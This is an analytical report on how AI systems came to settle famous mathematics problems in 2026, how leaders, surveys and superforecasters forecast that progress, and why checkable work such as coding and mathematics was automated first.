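| Navier–Stokes equations | Whether the equations for flowing water and air can break down | Proved in September 2026 that they can when an outside force acts; a proof without the force awaits its computer calculation |
| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | Whether the theory behind the force inside protons is mathematically sound, and whether its particles have a minimum mass | First half proved in October 2026; second half open |
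| P versus NP | Whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check | Open |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | How to tell the number of rational solutions of certain cubic equations | Open, with partial results from OpenAI |
| Hodge conjecture | Whether certain features of shapes that equations define come from simpler pieces | Open, with partial results from OpenAI |

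The Navier–Stokes result is the most contested. About 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours and found a force that makes a fluid's motion blow up in finite time. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists it among the theorems that now have formal proofs, so the argument is not over correctness. Critics object that a specially designed force exploits a loophole in how the Clay Institute worded the problem, and OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a proof of blow-up without any force, but they had not published the key calculation by late November.

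P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most researchers think that some problems, such as very large sudokus, are much slower to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it. Another open question, not on the Clay list, is whether the ranks of elliptic curves, which measure how rich their rational solutions are, have an upper limit.

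### The forecast dates and the actual dates

Amodei's earliest date, 2026, was right for the part about theorems. But his definition of powerful AI required all the abilities together, and even the "one to two years" in his January 2026 forecast runs until January 2028. Altman's forecast of novel insights in 2026 came true easily, at least in mathematics.

Szegedy named the right year if a superhuman mathematician is one that settles questions people had failed to settle for generations. If it must also work without human direction, the Riemann proof does not meet the standard, because Alpöge steered it. The invariant subspace counterexample comes closer to meeting it, but people at Anthropic presumably chose the problem.

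Even people who followed mathematics closely were too cautious in their predictions about AI, whereas Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code months or years before it did. A week before the Riemann proof, outside forecasters still expected one around 2035. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem*, a September report in The Information, may instead have predicted too much. Its keywords include the Hodge conjecture, which is still open, although OpenAI did prove half of the Yang–Mills problem a month later.

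Hassabis's distinction between solving problems and posing them has held up so far. Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, the Jacobian conjecture dates from 1884, and people also posed the problems about matrices and invariant subspaces. The August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis comes closest to being a counterexample. Anthropic had asked only for a proof, and it describes the improved bound as an unintended by-product that Claude offered to write up as a paper. Claude had found a worthwhile result that nobody had requested, but the result made progress on a question that number theorists were already asking.

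## Did the leaders forecast better than others?

Amodei's predicted date for code was too early, and outside forecasters' predicted date for the Riemann hypothesis was about nine years too late. These errors are hard to compare. Comparison is easier when forecasters give probabilities for defined events, because a simple formula can then score each forecast.

### Scoring the March 2025 forecast

One common way to score a forecast is to take the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, which gives a score in bits. A forecaster who was certain and right scores zero, and everyone else scores below zero. Forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they really believe.

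When Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code in "three to six months", he gave no probability, but Redwood Research worked one out. If he expected this to happen after about four and a half months, his forecast implied a chance of roughly 65% that it would happen within six. AI did not write 90% of Anthropic's merged code in that time, an outcome to which his forecast gave a 35% chance. A sceptic who gave the forecast a 15% chance would have given that outcome 85%, and so scores better than Amodei by log2(0.85/0.35), or about 1.3 bits. Had the forecast come true in time, Amodei would have scored better by log2(0.65/0.15), or about 2.1 bits.

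A lead of 1.3 bits means that the sceptic gave the actual outcome 2.4 times as much probability as Amodei did. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the sceptic by about 71 to 29. That is a modest shift, and showing who forecasts better would take several more forecasts.

The score also depends on how confident Amodei was in his prediction, and he never gave a probability. If he was 90% sure, the sceptic's lead grows to 3.1 bits, and if he thought the chances were even, it shrinks to 0.8. Redwood put its own gain at a little over one bit, but it hadn't written down a probability beforehand either, so both probabilities in its calculation were estimated afterwards. It is also unclear who forecast better, because Amodei didn't define whose code he meant. If only Anthropic's most automated teams count, he was roughly on time, and the 2.1-bit lead could be his.

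Redwood worried that criticism like its own would lead company heads to avoid specific predictions, and promised to praise those who make short-term forecasts that people can check. That seems fair, since Amodei's forecast was loose but most of his peers made no forecast that anyone could score even this roughly.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

The best record of what specialists outside the companies' leadership expected is an October 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues when various tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced companies could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to. Each person was asked about only four of 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates.

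The respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a website that takes payments, working from a specification with no further human help. Nobody seems to have tested exactly that, but by early 2026 models could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours about half the time, so their date was probably a year or two too late.

Their forecasts for mathematics were much less accurate. They expected AI to take 22 years to produce theorems worthy of top journals and 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September 2026 (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*), and the Riemann proof followed in November.

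The survey's definition of "feasible" makes the error larger, because a result that a company achieved in September 2026 counts as feasible by about September 2025. The respondents predicted 27 years, and the actual time was about two. The Riemann proof did not meet the question's requirement that AI work "without more input from humans", but using the invariant subspace result instead moves the date by only a few months.

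The 22-year forecast is still unresolved because the question asked for a system that routinely comes up with theorems as well as proving them. The respondents expected that ability to come five years before a solution to a famous problem, but the order now appears to be reversed.

The same people expected that in 17 years a robot would be able to wire a new house, so they thought electricians' work would be automated before research mathematics. When 774 of them named an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers. That category includes their own profession, and people may overrate the difficulty of what they do. Still, this answer is nearly the opposite of what Liang, Amodei and Hassabis said over the next two years or so.

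The survey has weaknesses that could have shifted the dates. Only 15% of those invited took part, although checks on who answered found no sign of a large bias. The wording of the questions mattered more. Half the respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability of the event by a given year. The first group expected machines to outperform people at every task in 17 years and the second group in 34, with a combined estimate of 24. If the wording had a similar effect on the question about famous problems, the first group would have said about 2042, which is still 16 years late.

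### Two panels with superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests) and subject experts. One question was about an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

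On the Olympiad question, the experts scored 1.9 bits better than the superforecasters, who scored 4.4 bits worse than someone who had given a 50% chance. Amodei's 90% forecast, on Redwood's reading, scored only half a bit worse than a 50% forecast would have. Few people in 2022 would have given the Olympiad question even odds, so 50% is a demanding baseline there. But the calculation shows how much a forecaster loses by treating something as nearly impossible when it isn't.

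The Olympiad forecasts were the worst of the four on AI, though not by much. On three standard tests of language models, including one in mathematics, the experts assigned a 21% to 44% chance to the scores that models achieved, and the superforecasters assigned 7% to 20%. These forecasters weren't cautious about technology in general, since they expected direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, to collect at least 32 times as much in 2024 as it did.

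Two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue, did as well as individual forecasters across the tournament's 38 settled questions.

The institute later set up a standing panel of experts, which also underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 4% a year. AI reached that milestone within about a year of the forecast.

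### Months early and decades late

| Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code | Amodei, March 2025: by September 2025 | Late at Anthropic; not yet true of software in general |
| AI builds a payment site unaided | AI researchers, 2023: at least even odds by 2028 | Probably feasible by early 2026 |
| Olympiad gold | Tournament, 2022: 2.3% (superforecasters) and 8.6% (experts) | July 2025 |
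| AI solves a famous open problem | AI researchers, 2023: 2050. Expert panel, 2025: 60% by 2040. Amodei, 2024: as early as 2026 | September to December 2026 |

On these figures, the leaders were too early on coding by months and the surveys were too late on mathematics by decades. This comparison favors the leaders, because a six-month forecast can't be early by decades until decades have passed. It is fairer to compare each error with the length of the forecast. Twenty-one months after March 2025, AI was not writing 90% of the world's code, so on the plainest reading Amodei's six months was too short by a factor of at least 3.5, and the factor is still growing. The AI researchers' 27 years was too long by a factor of about nine, counting to the day OpenAI announced its result. The researchers still did worse, but by much less than the gap between months and decades suggests.

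The leaders also deserve only partial credit for mathematics. Amodei wrote that powerful AI *could* arrive as early as 2026, which is a weaker claim than expecting it then. If no famous problem had been solved until 2032, he could reasonably have said that his forecast allowed for it.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached a similar ranking when he compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. His rule of thumb is to read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. This works for Amodei's forecast if it was about Anthropic. It fails for software in general, because agents were starting just over 40% of GitHub's pull requests when the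 18 months ended in September 2026.

### Choosing the famous forecasts afterwards

The choice of which forecasts to include can determine the result of such a comparison. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades what it calls the loudest public predictions. By early September 2026 it had settled five and marked only one as correct, the Olympiad gold medal. Amodei's 90% was among the four misses, along with forecasts by Altman and Elon Musk. Predictions usually get attention by being bold, so a list of the loudest will contain many that were too early. The 2022 forecast that gave the Olympiad a 2.3% chance was a larger error, but it made no headlines and so isn't on the list.

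People can also choose forecasts because they came true. Szegedy looks prescient for having named 2026 as the year of the superhuman mathematician, but if twenty people had each picked a different year between 2025 and 2044, one of them was bound to be right, and journalists would have looked up that person in November. His record is more convincing than that because he had been saying something similar for years, but a single success can't rule out luck. Critics can likewise choose forecasts because they failed. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, and critics naturally quote the two on mathematics.

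The Riemann hypothesis is less open than earlier results to the objection that AI merely found the famous problems that happened to suit it. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, points out that people had long named this problem as a warning sign.

The cleanest test chooses the questions and forecasters in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on such a test, in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. The results were the opposite of the surveys'.

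| Measure | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These 421 forecasters were almost exactly right on mathematics and slightly too optimistic on coding. They had a much easier task than the 2023 respondents because they were predicting one year ahead on tests with known starting scores. Amodei had similar advantages when he guessed in November 2024 that models would reach 90% on such programming tasks in ten months, but the forecasters came closer than he did.

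*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years, was also too optimistic about coding. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report that they had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. They found that overall progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. Too much optimism about coding was therefore common among people who expected rapid progress, whether or not they ran a company. The test may be part of the reason. Epoch found that the models it had run had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a score of 90% may have been nearly out of reach.

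### Where the sceptics were right

Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, and Krishna of IBM answered that 20–30% was more likely. Krishna's estimate was much better for the industry as a whole in 2025, though it was too low for Google and Anthropic and looks dated now.

Redwood also correctly predicted that Amodei would miss his date, and its estimate of how late he would be was approximately right. Employment data up to March 2026 still support Levie and Manyika, who were among those who doubted that AI would soon replace engineers. Epoch's article quotes Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the pessimists do. Revenue doesn't fit that pattern, because even a group of optimists underestimated it by almost half.

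In mathematics, the sceptics have had to revise their views. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who had told Nature he was puzzled by the lack of big discoveries, bet in March 2025 that AI would not produce a paper good enough for a top journal. Most doubters made no such bet. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that Litt conceded in August 2026, three months before the Riemann proof.

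### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters now disagree more about the next few years than they did about the last few. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast when AI would outperform professionals who are better than 90% of their colleagues. AI would have to do this in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks and for no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

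Those dates assume that it happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the odds reach 50% in roughly 2057. That is when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), halfway between the experts' 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

The panel's short-term forecasts began to look slow while the survey was still open. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the longest software task a model could complete 80% of the time would take a person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours in April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The increase from 1.5 to 3.1 hours was more than four fifths of the growth the median expert had expected by December.

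At the other extreme is the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) reports that every forecaster in the group thinks a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The panel's experts put the chance of something comparable by 2039 at about 20% (80% of 25%).

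Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past. They calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speedup. Less than three months earlier, even their model's fastest forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. If METR is right, the group underestimated the speedup nearly as badly as the superforecasters underestimated AI's performance on the Olympiad.

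The group's dates have also moved back and forth. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. A date that shifts by years within a few months is weak evidence for any particular year, even though forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes. The November date also rests heavily on a single report about one company.

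Others have moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon. Many of these people were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the conclusion separately.

The AI Futures Project, an independent forecasting group, now gives an earlier date than OpenAI's target of March 2028 for a fully automated researcher. OpenAI's target was 23 months away when Pachocki confirmed it, and applying Todd's rule to it gives a range from March 2028 to about January 2032. This is only a rough guide, because Todd based the rule on much shorter forecasts. The late end of the range matches the median forecast in the sceptical Redwood post of October 2025, which was that research engineering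 at the leading company would be fully automated by the start of 2032.

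## Did coding and mathematics move first because they can be checked?

The leaders could be right that AI would reach coding and mathematics first but wrong about the reason. The predicted order has largely held. The AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey expected a robot to wire a house before a computer did research mathematics, and the opposite happened. The reason is harder to test because code has many advantages. A computer can run it, the internet has plenty of it, programmers try new tools early, writing it doesn't require a robot, and AI companies want coding tools for their own work. Any of these could explain the progress in coding, so the useful evidence comes from work that has some of these advantages but not others.

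### The rival explanations

| Explanation | Why coding would go early | What else should happen if this is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Checkability | Unit tests quickly show whether an attempt worked | Any work with a quick, reliable check moves early, and work without one lags |
| Plenty of text | People have published huge amounts of code | Fields with the most public writing lead, including fiction |
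| Written context | Source code records most of what a newcomer needs to know | Work lags where the knowledge is in people's heads |
| No physical world | A program exists only on a computer | Desk work moves well before manual work |
| "Language is easy" | Code is a kind of language | Most tasks that consist of text move at about the same time |
| Early adopters | Programmers like new tools | Programmers lead in using AI, but not necessarily in what it can do |
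| Company choice | AI companies use code and sell it | Progress follows the companies' attention, and checkable work that they ignore lags |

Patel suggested the written-context explanation to Amodei, and Douglas gave company choice as part of his own account. The remark about language comes from Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that LeCun credited the success of language models to the fact that "language is easy". He contrasted language with the physical world, pointing out that AI systems can pass the bar exam and write code but no one has a domestic robot. LeCun has a stake in this, since his new company builds models that learn from video. His remark may well explain why language models advanced faster than robots, but it doesn't explain why AI would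 advance faster at code than at other kinds of text.

Household robots are also a problem for the simplest form of the checkability explanation. Anyone can see at a glance whether a robot has cleared a table, but each attempt takes minutes, and then somebody has to put the dishes back. Reinforcement learning needs attempts that are quick and easy to repeat as well as results that are easy to check, and software provides both. This may explain much of the advantage that non-physical tasks have over physical ones.

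Having plenty of text clearly helps. Machine translation was in everyday use years before a model could write a useful program, although no computer can reliably tell a good translation from a bad one. Text also gives a model its starting point, since DeepSeek's method worked on a model already trained on a good deal of mathematics and code. Beyond that, the amount of text doesn't predict very well the order in which tasks are automated. People have published far more fiction than Lean code, yet AI has written a 17-million-line proof in Lean, while Amodei still listed writing a novel among the tasks he was unsure of.

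Early adoption can explain who uses AI, but not what AI can do. As Amodei noted, startups adopt a tool like Claude Code months before large companies do, though the tool is the same for both. That helps explain why AI's share of code rose so fast. It can't explain the results in mathematics, because staff at AI companies produced the Riemann proof and the Jacobian counterexample with their own models, without waiting for mathematicians to change how they work.

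Companies' choice of what to work on is harder to dismiss as an explanation. In late November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of a 1979 conjecture that certain algebraic problems have no fast solution, and OpenAI released its own a few hours later, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics. The two companies were plainly after the same target, but both proofs had also passed Lean, so the case can't separate the effect of the companies' interest in the problem from that of the ease of checking the answer.

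### Olympiad proofs that no program could check

OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model, which wrote its proofs in English, is the best test of whether a model can learn without an automatic check. Alexander Wei (not the Jason Wei of verifier's law) did most of the work on the method. In his announcement, reproduced in the LessWrong post *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, he described Olympiad answers as "hard-to-verify, multi-page proofs" and wrote that progress on them required going beyond reinforcement learning with "clear-cut, verifiable rewards".

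He said the same in the interview with Sequoia Capital. Earlier work on reinforcement learning had mostly used rewards that could be checked, and the team was first excited by improvement on tasks without them. The three researchers deliberately chose English over Lean. Wei thought informal reasoning applies to much more of the world than anyone can put into a formal language. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* confirms that the model had no tools or internet access during the exam. It therefore could not run its drafts through a checker the way a coding agent runs its program.

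OpenAI hired former Olympiad medallists from outside the company to grade the proofs. Three graded each proof, and they agreed every time on whether it was correct. Wei's colleague Noam Brown, who studied mathematics at university, said he wasn't able to grade the proofs.

OpenAI marked the exam that way, but it must have used a much faster method to grade most of the model's training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training, and a medallist who took 20 minutes to grade each one would need almost 900 years of full-time work. OpenAI probably used another model as the judge, but it has not described its method.

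A commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* disputed that proofs are hard to verify, and wanted to see results in a field where checking really is difficult before believing that the method would generalise. The objection is fair, because experts nearly always agree about a proof, whereas critics often disagree about a novel. Still, an Olympiad proof is harder to check than a sum, because judges need time and training to reach a verdict.

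The result therefore counts against a strict version of the checkability argument, which requires that a computer can do the checking. It is compatible with a looser version, which requires only a right answer that competent people agree on. The proofs offer weak support for the looser version. Their correctness was excellent, but Wei called their style "a little atrocious", and checking can't settle whether style is good. The support is weak because he also said the team knew how to make the proofs more readable and hadn't put much effort into it.

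Checkability does not explain the model's one failure. Problem six was as easy to grade as the other five, and the team used a lot of computing power on it, but the model finally answered that it did not have a solution. Wei said that hard problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, often need a leap of insight, and that models do better when a solution consists of many smaller steps. So when tasks are equally easy to check, other factors determine which ones a model can do.

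The interviewer also asked whether the Physics Olympiad would be harder. Wei said it would, because that contest includes experiments, though he expected the model to do well on the written part. Examiners can mark both parts, so the difference he expected comes from the physical work, not from whether the answers can be checked.

### A checkable record that moved quickly and then slowed

Results about elliptic curves can be checked about as reliably as any. These curves have equations like y² = x³ + Ax + B, and mathematicians look for points on them whose coordinates are both whole numbers or fractions. On a curve of rank 1, all such points can be constructed from a single one by drawing lines and reflecting. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on. Curves of high rank are extremely hard to find.

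Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* challenged AI to find a curve of rank at least 30. An entrant submits five whole numbers that define the curve and 30 x-coordinates. A program works out the matching y-coordinates, rejects any that aren't fractions or whole numbers, and tests whether the points are independent. The result is indisputable, and a higher rank is always better, so the challenge has nearly all the properties that Jason Wei's law requires.

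People had the same check for decades, and it didn't help them much. Getting from rank 28 to rank 29 took 18 years, until 2024. In August 2026, Claude found a curve of rank at least 30 and, three days later, one of rank at least 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Levent Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell, who both know the field well, used a fairly simple prompt and a version of Claude that the public can't use. The check didn't change in August, so it can't explain why the progress came then, but it may explain why a capable model could use its ability here so quickly.

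By mid-October Samuel Li and the mathematicians Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun, who had set the 2024 record, had a curve of rank at least 32. theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on the social network Mathstodon that they "have the record again". Anyone with suitable software can test the 32 points printed in *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), on the mathematician Andrej Dujella's website.

Quanta Magazine treated the race in November as a sign of AI's current limits. It attributed the rise from 29 to 32 to AI-assisted searches using a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006. Epoch had hoped that an AI would need a useful new idea to solve its problem. Checking the curve can't encourage new ideas, because a curve found by a better search with an old idea also passes.

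Number theorists most want to know whether ranks have an upper limit, and only a proof can settle that, however many examples are found. Even determining the exact rank of the new curves relies on two unproved conjectures, because finding 31 independent points shows that the rank is at least 31 but doesn't rule out a 32nd independent point. The easily checked part of the problem advanced by three steps in two months, with no progress on whether ranks have a limit.

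### Forecasts and research proposals

Forecasting questions have clear answers, but they arrive late. Someone who predicts an election has to wait for the result, and one result is poor evidence about whether 70% was the right probability. If AI learned early only the tasks that can be checked quickly, it should have been slow to learn forecasting.

AI systems caught up with professional forecasters within about a year. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

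This is weaker evidence against the checkability explanation than it looks, because training doesn't have to wait for the events being forecast. If each training step took three months to check, a run as long as DeepSeek's, with 10,400 steps, would last 2,600 years. A company can instead train on old questions and check the answers instantly, as long as the text given to the model dates from before the events. If the builders of these systems trained them this way, forecasting is another example of learning from checkable rewards. If they didn't, it is one of the better examples of skill that carried over from other work. The tie is consistent with both. It also fits the text and written-context explanations, because forecasters work mostly from public news.

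Judging research proposals is different, because no later result will settle which proposal is better. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested models' judgment in *TASTE*, where a model chooses the better of two AI safety research proposals and its choice is compared with expert labels. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in nineteen tests out of twenty, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

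People's score of 77% is also low. Experts disagree with the labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs, so a model that perfectly imitated a human judge would score only 27 points above guessing. The August model was already 10 points above. The test is also so small that it may not have shown a modest improvement between August and November, though it would probably have shown a large one.

These results count against two of the rival explanations. The proposals consist entirely of text, so "language is easy" doesn't explain why models do so much worse on them than on code. AI companies badly want this skill because they hope to automate their own research, so a lack of interest is an unlikely cause. Checkability fits the results, since nobody can quickly find out which of two research plans would have worked better. The written-context explanation fits equally well, because experienced researchers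 judge proposals partly by failures they have seen but seldom publish.

### Does skill at checkable work carry over?

If models trained on checkable work also improve at everything else, checkability determines only what is automated first, and the rest should follow soon. Otherwise, a large part of skilled work could take much longer to automate. Patel and Amodei argued about this in February 2026, after Amodei said that his main doubt concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars.

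Patel replied that the emphasis on verification suggested "a lack of belief that these models are generalized". He said that people become good at things that give them a clear reward and also at things that don't. Amodei said that generalisation was why he was almost sure. "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't," he said.

Patel objected that Amodei seemed to be describing a spectrum on which some fields would pull away from others, and that people don't improve that way. Amodei replied that he could turn out to be wrong if AI does all the checkable things and many of the skills carry over, but "we don't fully color in the other side of the box". He did not see it as a yes-or-no question.

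Patel then argued that if generalisation was weak, AI might not even automate software engineering, because part of the job, as Amodei did it, was writing long memos about his grand vision. Amodei said that such memos were part of running a company, not of software engineering, but accepted that engineers write design documents. He thought models were already pretty good at writing comments on code. He said he was making much weaker claims than he believed, to keep the two issues separate.

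Amodei gave no example or measurement of the carry-over he said he was seeing. His fullest argument for it was an analogy with the first GPT models, which he made earlier in the interview. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of text, which Amodei remembered as fan fiction, and did not generalise well to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sweep of the internet. When he gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern with a rough version of linear regression (fitting a straight line to data), which nobody had taught it. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as training spreads to more kinds of task.

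Patel had asked why, in that case, companies were paying for training exercises to teach models to use Slack or a particular piece of software. He paraphrased an objection he associated with the AI researcher Rich Sutton, that a system with a human-like ability to learn wouldn't need such exercises. Amodei said the aim was to gather enough variety for the model to generalise, not to cover every skill.

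The analogy supports Patel's view about as much as Amodei's. GPT-1 generalised badly because it was trained on narrow text, and GPT-2 did better because its text was broad. By the same reasoning, a model that practised only mathematics and code would transfer relatively little of that skill to other work, and would improve there mainly as companies found ways to reward that work. Companies would need checks, or judges good enough to replace them, in many more fields. Checkability would then matter for a long time, though less as each new kind of exercise was added.

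### A growing gap?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They argue that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research give too favourable a picture because they use tasks whose success is easy to verify. In their own project, CRUX, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected.

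Leading conferences also reject most papers written by people, but that word suggests these were not close calls. The finding is good evidence of a gap, but weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because a single round of papers can't show a trend. The three plan to repeat the exercise with newer models, which would show one.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looked at extrapolations from benchmark scores of how long a task AI should be able to finish 80% of the time. He compared them with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

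This comparison is useful because much of it stays within one kind of workplace. People at OpenAI and Google adopt AI early, work at computers and have strong reasons to want it to succeed, so those factors can't explain the difference. But real tasks differ from benchmark tasks in more than how easily they can be checked. They are vaguer and depend on things nobody has written down, and someone at the company decides which ones to give to an AI. The ratios also depend on an extrapolation, and each company measures its tasks in its own way. Naam's figures show that benchmarks overstate what AI can do, but not how much of the overstatement comes from the ease of checking.

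### Telling the explanations apart

Two of the explanations fit nearly all of these cases, if the first is stated loosely: work moves early when competent judges agree on the right answer and a model can easily make many attempts. An automatic check speeds this up a great deal, but the Olympiad proofs suggest that a model can learn without one. The second explanation, written context, fits about as well. The record on code also supports it, since Cognition found that models struggle to respect limits nobody has written down.

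Company choice probably decides which of the suitable tasks get attention, but it can't fully explain why coding and mathematics moved first, because companies very much want to automate the judging of research and are failing at it. Having plenty of text seems to be necessary to start automating a task. The explanations that "language is easy" and that the work doesn't involve the physical world distinguish desk work from manual work, but they can't explain why one desk job would be automated before another.

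An experiment could separate checkability from most of the rival explanations by comparing two kinds of task from the same software projects. Tests would determine whether the first kind was done correctly. Experienced maintainers would judge the second kind on something tests can't capture, such as whether a design will be easy to change in two years. The researchers would train a copy of a model on the first kind only, then score the original and the copy on both. Both kinds would have the same programmers, published code and interest from companies, and neither would involve physical work. Keeping the written context equal would take more care, because the maintainers would have to write down everything they take into account for both kinds.

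If the copy gained 30 points on the tested tasks and 6 on the judged ones, a fifth of the improvement would have carried over. Amodei's view implies that this fraction would be high, while Patel's worry implies that it would be low. Giving a second copy the same amount of extra training on ordinary text would show how many of the 6 points would have come anyway.

To tell whether coding and mathematics moved first because they can be checked or because companies chose to work on them, someone would have to look at checkable work that the companies have neglected. The simpler parts of a tax return, which Douglas thought models could learn quickly, may be an example. If a company assigned someone to work on them and its model was still unreliable at them a year later, neglect would not explain the model's unreliability.

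## How do the companies' commercial interests bear on these claims?

The companies whose leaders predicted that coding would be automated first also sell coding tools. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, a month before Amodei forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code. Claude Code's run-rate revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) reached $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to Inter Capital. PitchBook (2026) also gives the $2.5 billion figure and thinks Claude Code protects Anthropic from competitors more than its models' test scores do.

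### What coding is worth to the companies

Anthropic's total run-rate revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, and Amodei told Patel that the company added "another few billion" in January. Claude Code therefore accounted for roughly a fifth of the total. That share excludes what the makers of other coding tools, such as Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, paid to use Claude in them. VentureBeat saw these partnerships as a weakness for Anthropic, since Microsoft had also invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

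Total run-rate revenue then rose to $47 billion in May (Fortune, 2026) and to about $80 billion by the end of October, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes the growth largely to companies' demand for Claude's coding abilities.

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. Sacra, drawing on the prospectus, reports that 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage fees and 21% from subscriptions, but this does not separate coding from other work. According to the prospectus, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, non-coding users of Claude's enterprise version spend less than $75 a month on average. Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers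 paid an average of about $2.2 million each over a year. At $75 a month, each would need more than 2,400 non-coding users to spend that much, so most of that money probably comes from coding and from products that companies build on Claude.

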